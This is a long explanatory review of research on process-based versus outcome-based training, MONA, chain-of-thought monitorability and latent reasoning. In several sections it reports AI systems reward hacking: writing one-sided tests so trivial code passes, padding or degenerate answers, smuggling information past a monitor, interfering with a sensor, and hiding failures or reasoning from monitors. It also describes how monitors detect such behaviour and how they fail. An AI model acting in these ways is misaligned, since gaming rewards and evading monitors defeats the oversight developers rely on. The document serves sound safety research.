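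In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano gives several reasons to prefer the second agent. It chooses each step by predicting what a person would think of that step, so nobody has to give it a measurable goal that it could game. People can read what passes between the stages and intervene. The model can also be smaller, and Christiano thinks a simpler model is less likely to be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well during training while secretly pursuing other goals.

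The first person to reply, apparently Habryka, disputed that AI would develop this way. He argued that AutoGPT, the best-known agent of the time, did not really work, and that splitting a task into subtasks rarely did better than a well-written prompt. He predicted that developers would instead use reinforcement learning to train agents on complicated tasks from start to finish, which he called one of the worst ways for AI to develop. Someone else pointed to Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well with the help of several hand-built components. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that OpenAI would solve the same problem mostly with reinforcement learning.

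Christiano guessed that training on end results would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked, probably less than RLHF had made. He was willing to bet that the gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers after a chain of thought would keep growing.

### School mathematics

Mathematics suits a comparison of the two kinds of training because a program can check the final answer while a person checks the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

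The researchers measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer and, among problems answered correctly, the share in which people found at least one faulty step. In one example, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave the correct answer, 12, so a check of only the final answer would reward the solution in full.

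For the most outcome-based version, the researchers showed the model five worked examples, had it attempt the training problems, and trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. For the process-based version, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people. In both cases the model then attempted each test problem 96 times, and the researchers took the most common answer.

They also trained reward models to choose among the 96 attempts. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer. A step reward model learns from people's judgments to predict whether the solution is correct so far. The table gives the main results.

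| Training | How the researchers chose an answer | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| People's solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
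| People's solutions, then reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| People's solutions, then reinforcement learning with a step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows support Ought's argument. The models are about equally accurate, but out of every 100 problems, the model trained on final answers gets about 15 right with faulty reasoning, compared with about 9 for the model trained on steps. Process-based training therefore reduced a kind of error that checking final answers can't detect.

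The last two rows weaken the argument. An outcome reward model, which had learned only from final answers, produced reasoning as sound as a step reward model did. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's scores agreed with people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the correctness of the final answers only 77%. They suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not happen outside mathematics. In mathematics a bad step usually leads to a bad answer, but a customer service system may get better ratings by manipulating customers.

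The figures for faulty steps are also uncertain. For the model in the first row, the share is 7.9% if two raters had to agree on a fault and 31.7% if one was enough. For the second row, the figures are 4.8% and 18%, so the two ranges overlap a good deal.

### A judge for every step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and much more human feedback. Labelers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The team collected about 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions and used them to train a step reward model based on GPT-4.

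The step reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, and the score of a solution is the product of these probabilities. A solution with three steps rated 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 scores about 0.34 because one step is probably wrong, while a solution with three steps each rated 0.85 scores about 0.61. An outcome reward model gives one score for the whole solution and has to learn for itself where solutions go wrong.

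The researchers used the same model to write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the solution it rated highest. The step reward model's choices were right for 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a collection of difficult competition problems. It beat the outcome reward model at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number increased. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to be in the models' training data, the step reward model got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

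This comparison was unfair because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, using the large step reward model in place of the labelers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the kind of feedback. Step feedback produced better reward models at every amount of data. The researchers think it helps because it shows the model where a mistake is, while a wrong final answer shows only that there is one.

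The result seemed to contradict the DeepMind study, in which the two methods performed similarly. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of feedback. They found that a little step feedback led to about the same performance as a lot of outcome feedback, and DeepMind had step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, which might lead more developers to adopt it. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualified the conclusion with "at least in the math domain" and said that nobody knew how far the result would generalise.

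The experiment supports the claim about performance better than the claim about safety. It measured correct final answers, and the researchers argued for the safety advantage without testing it. They also did not use the step reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result shows that the reward model is good at choosing among finished solutions, but not how a model would behave after long training to score well on it. The labelers could see the correct final answer while they worked, so their labels were not based on the steps alone. That was practical for mathematics, but Ought wanted process-based training mainly for tasks without a known answer.

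### DeepSeek and verifiable rewards

DeepSeek described the alternative in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained a pretrained model by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, without showing it any worked solutions. A program checked each final answer by comparing it with the known one or by running the code on tests. The model also earned a reward for placing its reasoning between the required markers, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

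The model attempts each problem 16 times, and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. Training makes everything in the correct attempts more likely, including any faulty steps that still led to the right answer.

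This simple method raised the first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. The model also began to write longer chains of thought, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had trained it to do so.

The result fits the prediction, made in the first reply to Christiano, that developers would train on end results. It goes against Christiano's guess that doing so would make little difference. But R1-Zero improved largely by reasoning at greater length in text, which Christiano had been willing to bet on. The text was often hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added a small reward for keeping to one language, though this slightly reduced performance.

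DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether they judged steps or results. It had found that models learned to exploit them during long training, and that retraining the reward models took a lot of computing power and complicated the whole process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) adds that DeepSeek tried step rewards early in the project and gave up on them partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether an intermediate step is correct.

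R1-Zero's chains of thought show why. It is unclear whether a remark such as "wait, let me check that again" is a step, or what would make it correct. A model may also notice a mistake and go back. OpenAI's labelers stopped at the first mistake, and one bad step keeps a product of probabilities low, so this scoring would penalize a model for an error it later corrected.

Judging final answers also took less work than judging steps. R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million attempts, roughly 70 times the number of solutions that OpenAI's labelers had judged. Many of the attempts were thousands of words long, and people could not have read them all. A learned reward model could have scored the steps instead, but DeepSeek did not trust one to stay reliable through so much training.

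### Attempts to revive step rewards

Other researchers have had similar trouble. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes three kinds of reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't want) in models trained on step rewards. In one, the scoring favoured solutions with fewer steps, so the model learned to write everything as a single step. In another, the model answered mathematics problems with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. The remedy was to add a reward for verifiably correct final answers.

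*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It rates outcome rewards as the hardest to game because they rely on known answers, and finds that step rewards encourage models to pad their solutions with empty steps. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against relying on step reward models alone, and uses a verifier to control when step rewards count.

Better step reward models might solve part of the problem. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains them without known answers, and one version writes out its reasons before judging each step. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model to judge proofs written in ordinary language, with help from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The reward counts both the sound steps the model accepts and the faulty ones it catches, so the model can't score well by approving everything. These methods reduce the need for human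 labelers, but a model in training may still find the judge's mistakes.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program. Each operation comes with a declaration of its inputs and required outputs, and the program checks every step against its declaration. For example, if a coding agent has to list failed payments, the program can reject a step that returns a customer's address. The program is much harder to game than a learned judge, but it can't verify that the agent has listed the right payments.

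Most of these researchers want step rewards because these rewards give a model more information to learn from. Whether a model trained this way is also safer depends on where the step rewards come from.

### How MONA works

Rewarding each step doesn't by itself stop an agent from planning to game later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for all the steps, so an agent can learn to take an early step only because it makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a way to prevent this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

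In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises:

reward now + *d* × next reward + *d*² × the reward after that + …

The number *d*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval:

reward now + approval now

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current ones. Christiano proposed something similar in 2014, and in the 2023 discussion he again recommended rewarding actions based on an overseer's opinion of them, never on their consequences.

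The team's main experiment let a coding agent influence its own evaluation. The agent, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a description of a small programming task and wrote about ten tests for it. Another language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole task. The agent then wrote the program, and its second reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

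Suppose the task is to decide whether a year is a leap year. A thorough set of tests includes difficult cases such as 1900, which was not a leap year, and 2000, which was. A one-sided set lists only leap years, so "yes" is the correct answer to every test, and a program that always answers "yes" passes them all. The rewards might look like this, with invented figures and later rewards counted in full (*d* = 1):

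| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | What ordinary training credits to the tests | What MONA credits to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| One-sided | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training makes the one-sided tests more likely because they lead to a higher total, while MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer them. If the overseer also predicted that thorough tests would be more useful, and gave them an approval score of 0.8 and the one-sided tests 0.2, MONA would favour the thorough tests by 1.8 to 1.2. The experiment left out these approval scores so that both methods learned from the same rewards.

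Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent ten times with each method. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write easy tests and poor programs. It got high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests that it never saw. The MONA agent got lower rewards, but its programs did better on the separate tests. A developer who looked only at the rewards would have concluded that MONA had an alignment tax, even though its programs were better.

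The experiment is small and somewhat artificial. It had only two steps, and Gemini was already so good at these tasks that the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this instruction affected how it learned. MONA also prevented reward hacking in two other settings, where agents given ordinary training learned to get forbidden information past a monitor or to interfere with a sensor.

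MONA stops working if results influence the approval. In one test, the researchers let a fixed model finish the task after each action and used its final score as the approval. The agent learned to leave hints that the fixed model acted on, and the reward hacking returned. Many newer step rewards also depend on results. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds the correctness of the final answer to the reward for each earlier step. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of methods for training agents, describes others that reward a step for making the right final answer more likely. This is probably harmless when a model solves a mathematics problem on its own. For an agent that can edit its own tests, it restores the incentive that Ought's approach and MONA were meant to remove.

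### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer would reject. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of this move, known as Move 37, so a MONA agent would probably never have played it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation because an overseer often can't tell a brilliant strategy from one that exploits a mistake in the reward. Go doesn't have such mistakes because its rules define winning exactly.

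Critics of process-based training expect its disadvantages to grow as AI systems improve. Suppose an agent halfway through a long repair wants to ask the card company which time zone its records use. The answer may reveal the cause of the fault, but a reviewer who has not followed the work can't tell this question from many other sensible ones. To judge it well, she might have to repeat much of the investigation herself. On this view, process-based training may work as well as or better than training on results for weak systems, but much worse for the most capable ones.

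Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could put much more effort into approval during training, even running a research project to judge one action. Developers can also divide the work into the largest steps that people can judge accurately. Both would cost money, and dividing the work might make the agent less useful.

MONA also leaves other dangers in place. An agent can still cheat within a single step, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests. It can flatter or mislead the overseer to win approval. It may also have learned long-term goals in another part of its training, and MONA would not remove them. Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They wanted to study the trade-off before anyone needed the method.

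### Why the advantage of 2023 did not last

In 2023, OpenAI found that a learned judge of steps was better than a learned judge of results at choosing among finished solutions. DeepSeek instead used a program that checked answers to train the model itself. A learned judge of steps could be better than a learned judge of results and still be worse than the program, which takes almost no compute to run and is much harder to fool. The alignment tax of a safer design can therefore change from negative to positive because the standard design has improved.

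Uesato and colleagues had more or less predicted where each method would succeed. They advised developers to use outcome-based feedback when they have a reliable and complete measure of success, and process-based feedback otherwise. Competition mathematics comes close to having such a measure. Programming is further from it, since tests can miss important cases and an agent with access to the tests can change them.

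The evidence that supervising steps was safer gave developers little reason to accept worse performance. DeepMind's study of school mathematics found that it produced sounder reasoning at about the same accuracy, but an outcome reward model did nearly as well without step labels. OpenAI's study did not measure safety separately. MONA provides the most direct evidence, because its two agents received identical rewards and only one learned to cheat. But Farquhar and colleagues published it in the same month as DeepSeek's results, tested it only on small tasks, and did not yet recommend using it.

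Process-based training still has its best chance on the tasks Ought started from, where no program can check the result. DeepSeek had to use learned reward models for general requests such as writing, and it used them only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer use led to reward hacking. On such tasks, the alternative to reviewing steps is a reward model that is as easy to fool as a step reviewer.

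## Experiments on keeping reasoning in readable text

DeepSeek's training did not score most of the reasoning its model wrote before answering, but people could still read it. People who read a chain of thought without scoring it can learn what the model is about to do, and the model gains nothing in training by making the text look harmless. Ought wanted people to judge each step in order to reward it, but many safety researchers now want developers to leave the steps unrewarded so that they stay informative.

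Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict what a model does and why. For example, a coding agent is easy to monitor if it writes that it will delete a failing test before doing so. The reader, called a monitor, is usually another language model, because people can't read millions of chains. The monitor is only a safeguard, but the model's design determines whether the chain contains anything useful to read.

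### Why long reasoning passes through words

A transformer produces each word by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results only from the layers below it. At the top, the model picks a word, and only that word goes back to the bottom for the next pass. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the stack can handle in one pass, the model therefore has to write intermediate results into the text.

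Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can carry out one step, and a problem takes 500 steps in a row. The model needs at least five passes, so it has to write something down at the end of each of the first four. Real layers don't divide the work so neatly, but the number of layers still limits how many steps in a row a model can carry out in one pass.

Latent reasoning keeps the intermediate results as numbers. Some models feed the numbers from the top layer back to the bottom instead of choosing a word. Others, called looped models, send the numbers through the same layers several times before each word. If the model in the example ran its 100 layers twice per word, it would need only three passes and could write down two intermediate results instead of four. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small looped model from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Wang, Balappanawar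 and Zhang (2026) tested it in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*.

Developers have a good reason to want models that reason without text. A chain of thought can run to thousands of words, which the model has to produce one at a time. A few internal states may do the same reasoning faster and with less computation, but they leave no text to read. Reasoning in words is therefore a design choice, though most developers made it before anyone thought of it as a safety measure.

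### The case for protecting readable reasoning

About forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued for preserving the ability to monitor models' written reasoning in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They give two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal misbehaviour. On hard enough tasks, a transformer has to use the text as working memory. On easier tasks, it often writes out its reasoning anyway, and models that cheat have written remarks such as "Let's hack". This tendency is less dependable than the need for working memory, because training can change it.

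Even the first reason doesn't guarantee that a monitor will see the important part of the reasoning. The text might contain only the harmless part, or the model might use words in a way people can't decode. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most serious harms require long reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they leave open whether all of them do. An agent with access to a live database, for example, can destroy it with one short command.

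The first reason may also hold for fewer tasks over time. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) found that language models struggle to plan many steps ahead without writing out the steps, and treated this as a safety margin for monitoring. Wang and colleagues report that, later in 2026, other researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve some complex problems without a chain of thought. OpenAI itself found the model substantially less monitorable than its predecessors.

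*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that researchers should assume, until they learn otherwise, that reasoning happens mainly in a model's internal states and that the text is an imperfect report of it. It cites as evidence models that settle on an answer before writing out the argument for it. An incomplete report can still be enough for a monitor that only has to detect an agent planning to cheat, which is all that Korbak and colleagues claim, but it would not be enough for a monitor that needed a complete account of the model's reasoning.

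They expected several pressures to make reasoning less readable. Companies were using more reinforcement learning on final answers, which does not reward a model for writing clear English. Some developers reward the reasoning directly, for example for being short or inoffensive, and training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Training a model to give answers people like may affect its chain of thought, since the same network writes both. Developers might also switch to an architecture that reasons in internal activations instead of text.

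The second pressure conflicts with process-based training, because when reviewers reward good steps, they also encourage the model to write steps they like. Korbak and colleagues still think a developer might reasonably use process-based training if it made a model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and consider those results when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training, or explain in the system card why it chose a latent architecture. The paper makes no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but a company embarrassed by what they found might train the model to write more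 respectable reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) also calls for monitorability to count in development decisions. The Forum represents the leading AI companies, so its support shows that the idea is acceptable to them, though it doesn't commit them to acting on it.

### How researchers measure monitorability

Researchers can't observe a model's real reasons directly, so they supply one and check whether a monitor can detect it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question many times, with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is B". If the model chooses B more often with the hint, the hint must have caused some of those answers. The monitor reads the chains of thought and reports which answers the hint influenced.

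Suppose the model chooses B in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 80 of 100 runs with it. About 20 of those 80 answers would probably have been B anyway, so the hint accounts for about 60 of them, or 75%. Nobody can tell which 60 they are, so the researchers check only whether the monitor reports the hint often enough. If it does so in 48 of the 80 runs, or 60%, its sensitivity is 60% ÷ 75% = 0.8. The score is capped at 1.

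A monitor that suspected every answer would get a perfect score on this measure. Researchers therefore also measure specificity, the share of innocent runs that the monitor correctly clears. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, multiply the two:

monitorability = sensitivity × specificity

If the monitor in the example clears 90% of innocent runs, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run has a specificity of 0, so it scores 0.

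Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose a test that is easier to run and needs no hints. A language model grades each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on both legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The researchers grade only correct answers to hard questions, because on an easy question the model may reach the answer first and write an explanation afterwards. Five reasoning models from 2025 all scored above 95% of the maximum on both scales. When the researchers scrambled the text or deleted important steps to test the grader, the scores fell as they should. The test doesn't check for reasoning that is clear, complete and deliberately misleading.

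Readable reasoning may also fail to help a monitor detect a particular fault. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied models that looked for security flaws in code. They found signs of the relevant information inside the models, but a monitor that read the chains of thought did no better than one that always gave the most common verdict, although it was given the correct answer. In a second study, about hints from an authority, the monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven methods of examining the models failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Developers therefore have to test monitoring on the specific behaviour they are worried about, because they can't infer how well it will work from how readable the text is or how well anyone understands the network.

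### Longer reasoning from a smaller model

OpenAI researchers built a broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Besides giving hints, they set problems with only a few possible routes to the answer, so a correct answer shows that the model took one of them. They also used tasks whose outcome reveals misbehaviour, such as programming tasks that an agent supposedly can't pass without cheating. Monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only the model's actions. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI then used did not noticeably make monitoring harder.

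Many reasoning models have a setting for how long they reason. Guan and colleagues found that when a small model reasoned long enough to match a larger one that reasoned briefly, the small model was easier to monitor. This comparison holds capability fixed, so it is close to the one the safety condition requires. The result also supports Christiano's argument for agents that use a smaller model and do more of their work in text.

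The small model costs more to run because it writes many more words. Suppose the large model writes 1,000 words for each request at 1 cent per 100 words, and the small model needs 8,000 words at a fifth of that price. Each request costs 10 cents with the large model and 16 cents with the small one. A company that serves a million requests a day would pay an extra $60,000 a day for the more readable reasoning, and its customers might have to wait longer. Unlike the cost of reviewing steps during training, this alignment tax grows with every use of the product.

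This option is probably unavailable for the most capable systems, which most need monitoring. A company may have no smaller model that can match its largest one when the largest one also reasons at length. Guan and colleagues found another method that doesn't need a smaller model. After the model had answered, they asked it follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning behind its replies. This improves an existing safeguard without changing how anyone builds the model.

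Researchers who reran some of the published tests in 2026 found weaknesses in them. On the three sets of questions they tried with small DeepSeek models, only 3% to 24% of the questions qualified for the test because the hint had too little effect on the rest. The questions that qualified differed between models, which makes the models hard to compare. Some tasks that were meant to be impossible could also be solved honestly. One required a program of at most 96 characters, which was presumed impossible because the reference solution had 1,317, but a model found an honest solution with 93. The test would have counted this as cheating that the monitor missed. The researchers also doubt that a model's reporting of hints shows much about how it would report serious misbehaviour. These problems make small differences between models unreliable. They matter less for the finding about longer reasoning,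 which compares the same models at different settings, but it remains unclear how far that finding applies to dangerous behaviour.

### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Monitorability can also change unintentionally during training. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, varying the subject of the training tasks. Monitorability usually rose quickly over the first 300 steps and then levelled off. With training on mathematics alone, it fell slightly after its early peak. Tasks that test whether a model follows detailed instructions raised monitorability most. When the researchers added such tasks after other training, the larger model's best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

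Performance and monitorability did not reliably improve together in these experiments, and in some subjects one rose while the other fell. Allowing longer reasoning during training improved performance but seemed to limit the gains in monitorability. This qualifies OpenAI's finding that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor, suggesting that extra length helps only if it contains the right information. The experiments also give developers a fairly simple change to try, since many already train models to follow instructions.

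Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train for informative reasoning directly. Their method has the model answer each request several times, with a new chain of thought each time. It rewards a chain if it makes the answer that followed it more probable than the other chains do:

reward = log(chance of the answer after its own chain ÷ average chance of the answer across all the chains) ÷ length of the answer

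Suppose the model has to name the file that contains a fault in the payment page, and one of its four chains traces the fault to a file called "checkout". The probability that the model answers "checkout" is 0.8 after that chain, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so for a one-word answer the reward for the first chain is the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.98. If all four chains contained only vague remarks about thinking carefully, "checkout" would be equally likely after each and the reward would be 0.

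No monitor takes part in this training, so the model can't learn to satisfy a particular one. The method gives no extra reward for differences among the best quarter of chains, which concentrates training on the least informative ones. It also penalises the model for changing which answer follows from a given chain, because otherwise it could earn the reward by inventing a private code.

The researchers tried the method on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They first rewarded it for shorter reasoning, as a company might do to save money. This lowered its monitorability score, which combines legibility and coverage, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of hard science questions. The method then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On two other sets of questions, it recovered 42% and 24% of the loss, and accuracy on both stayed the same or improved.

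The method can add a lot of text, and therefore computation, when the starting model has not been trained to be brief. On a test of ethical judgments, a smaller version of GPT-OSS wrote about twice as many sentences after the training. Anwar and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning affected the answer, by looking for passages that noticeably changed the probability of the final choice. On the science questions, the share of chains with at least one such passage rose from 42% to at most 46%, which is within the margin of error. Much of the added text may therefore have little effect on the answer, even if it helps readers predict it.

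The method improved monitoring of unsafe behaviour. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, a monitor read part of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning and predicted whether the model's reply would be safe. The method raised the monitor's balanced accuracy from 60.5% to 70.2% (guessing gives 50%) and cut the model's unsafe replies from 26% to 19%. Monitoring also improved on two similar tests, but unsafe replies fell on only one. Another experiment started with a programming model that had learned to hide its failures. After the training, the model solved 49% of its tasks properly, up from 11%, and a monitor caught 37% of its remaining cheats, up from 1%.

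These results are good evidence that developers can improve monitorability without losing capability, at least in models of this size. But the researchers measured recovery in models they had deliberately damaged, and an AI judge scored the reasoning in the GPT-OSS experiment. The researchers haven't shown that the benefit lasts through further training or extends to faults that arise by accident in stronger agents.

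### Comparing text with latent reasoning

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested what people lose when a model no longer writes out its reasoning. They started from a language model with 1 billion parameters and compared versions that wrote out their steps, reasoned latently, or answered immediately. One latent version, CODI, learned to imitate the results of written reasoning. Another, SIM-CoT, also learned to make each latent state correspond to a written step.

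The models answered school mathematics problems and commonsense questions, and each monitor had to recognise when a hint had changed the answer. Some monitors read the reasoning as text, which for CODI meant translating its latent states into words. Others, called probes, used the numbers inside the model as it gave its answer. The table gives the chance that a monitor ranks a run in which the hint changed the answer above one in which it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The first figure in each cell is for questions like those used in training, and the second is for a different collection. The first figure was worked out from the reported changes.

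| How the model reasons | What the monitor uses | Mathematics | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Written reasoning | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| Text | Numbers inside the model | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | Latent states translated into words | 0.89, 0.83 | 0.77, 0.63 |
| Latent (CODI) | Numbers inside the model | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Numbers inside the model | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.78, 0.53 |

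On familiar mathematics questions, latent reasoning was only slightly harder to monitor than reasoning in text. On familiar commonsense questions, CODI's internal numbers were a better guide than those of the model that reasoned in text. The task affected how easy the reasoning was to monitor more than the form of reasoning did. When a hint changed an answer in mathematics, the answer contradicted the last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise, so a reader could see that something was wrong. In commonsense questions, the model could easily write a plausible argument for whatever the hint suggested.

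Text had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar commonsense questions, where the probes of both latent models lost much of their accuracy and SIM-CoT's did little better than guessing. Text also requires less preparation. An ordinary language model with no special training scored 0.87 on the new mathematics problems by reading the written reasoning. A probe needs access to the model's internal numbers and many labelled examples of the behaviour, and nobody has such examples for a danger they haven't thought of.

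Probes can also appear to work when they have found something trivial. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained probes to detect cheating in a tiny looped model. They scored a perfect 1, but so did probes on the same model before it had learned to cheat, and probes that saw only the model's input. The probes may have detected only that the input contained an opportunity to cheat. Ferreira and colleagues avoided this mistake because every run their monitors judged contained a hint. But their experiment was small, with a single kind of hint and models they had trained to rely on it.

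In mathematics, the model that reasoned in text was also the most accurate, solving 62% of the problems without hints, compared with about 56% for the latent models. On commonsense questions it did worst, with 63%, while the version that answered immediately got 68%. For these small models, the main drawback of reasoning in text was its length, and in mathematics, text reasoning made monitoring easier without reducing accuracy.

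The effect of looping on monitorability seems less simple. Wang and colleagues ran two Ouro models with six and eight loops instead of the usual four. On three of eight tasks, the extra loops made the reasoning less informative when the prompt discouraged the model from revealing what had influenced it. The smaller model's monitorability score on logic puzzles fell by 36 percentage points. The other five tasks showed no such consistent fall. The models did not generally write less or solve fewer problems with more loops, so neither change explains the result.

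The researchers also compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under normal conditions it scored 81% on average, while the others scored between 67% and 77%. This is weak evidence for looping, because the models also differed in their training data and in many other ways, and the score measures only sensitivity. But it shows that a looped model can still write useful reasoning. The amount of hidden computation before each word may matter more than whether a model uses loops.

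### What the experiments leave to developers

A company may keep its models reasoning in text only because a chain of thought gives better answers. Safety research meets the adoption condition only if it leads a company to keep a readable design that it would otherwise have abandoned, or to pay for longer reasoning that it doesn't need for performance. Outsiders can rarely see such decisions. Korbak and colleagues propose that companies explain their choice of architecture in system cards, which would make the effect of safety research easier to judge.

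Companies have some reasons of their own to keep reasoning readable. Engineers who read chains of thought have found bugs in their tests and caught models exploiting flaws in the reward, so losing the text would make their work harder. In the adoption inequality, this adds to a company's gain from the safer design. The cost of switching does less to protect readable reasoning, because looped models reuse ordinary transformer layers, and chips that favour transformers would therefore probably not discourage companies from adopting them.

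Developers also have to decide how much monitorability is enough, and they can't do that from a score alone. A monitor that raises many false alarms may be good enough for a coding agent if the developer can easily have the agent try again, but useless in an emergency, when somebody has to act at once. Nobody has shown how much more harm a fall like the one from 3.79 to 3.48 in Anwar and colleagues' experiment would cause.

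The choice will be hardest if latent reasoning becomes much more capable than reasoning in text. Ferreira and colleagues suggest hybrid models that do some of their reasoning in words and the rest internally, or that reserve some latent states for monitoring. For example, a developer could keep the plan for a repair in words and let the model do routine calculations internally. The developer would then need evidence that dangerous decisions appear in the part people can read.

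## Experiments on what models learn from training data

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may catch a dangerous plan, but the model still has the knowledge to carry it out. Developers can instead try to keep the model from gaining that knowledge, or a tendency to misbehave, during training. Most of what a language model knows comes from pretraining, so developers have to change either the text it learns from or the part of the network that stores what it learns.

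Corrections to a finished model tend to be easy to undo. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous questions, or try to make it forget a subject through further training, a method called unlearning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which retraining on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

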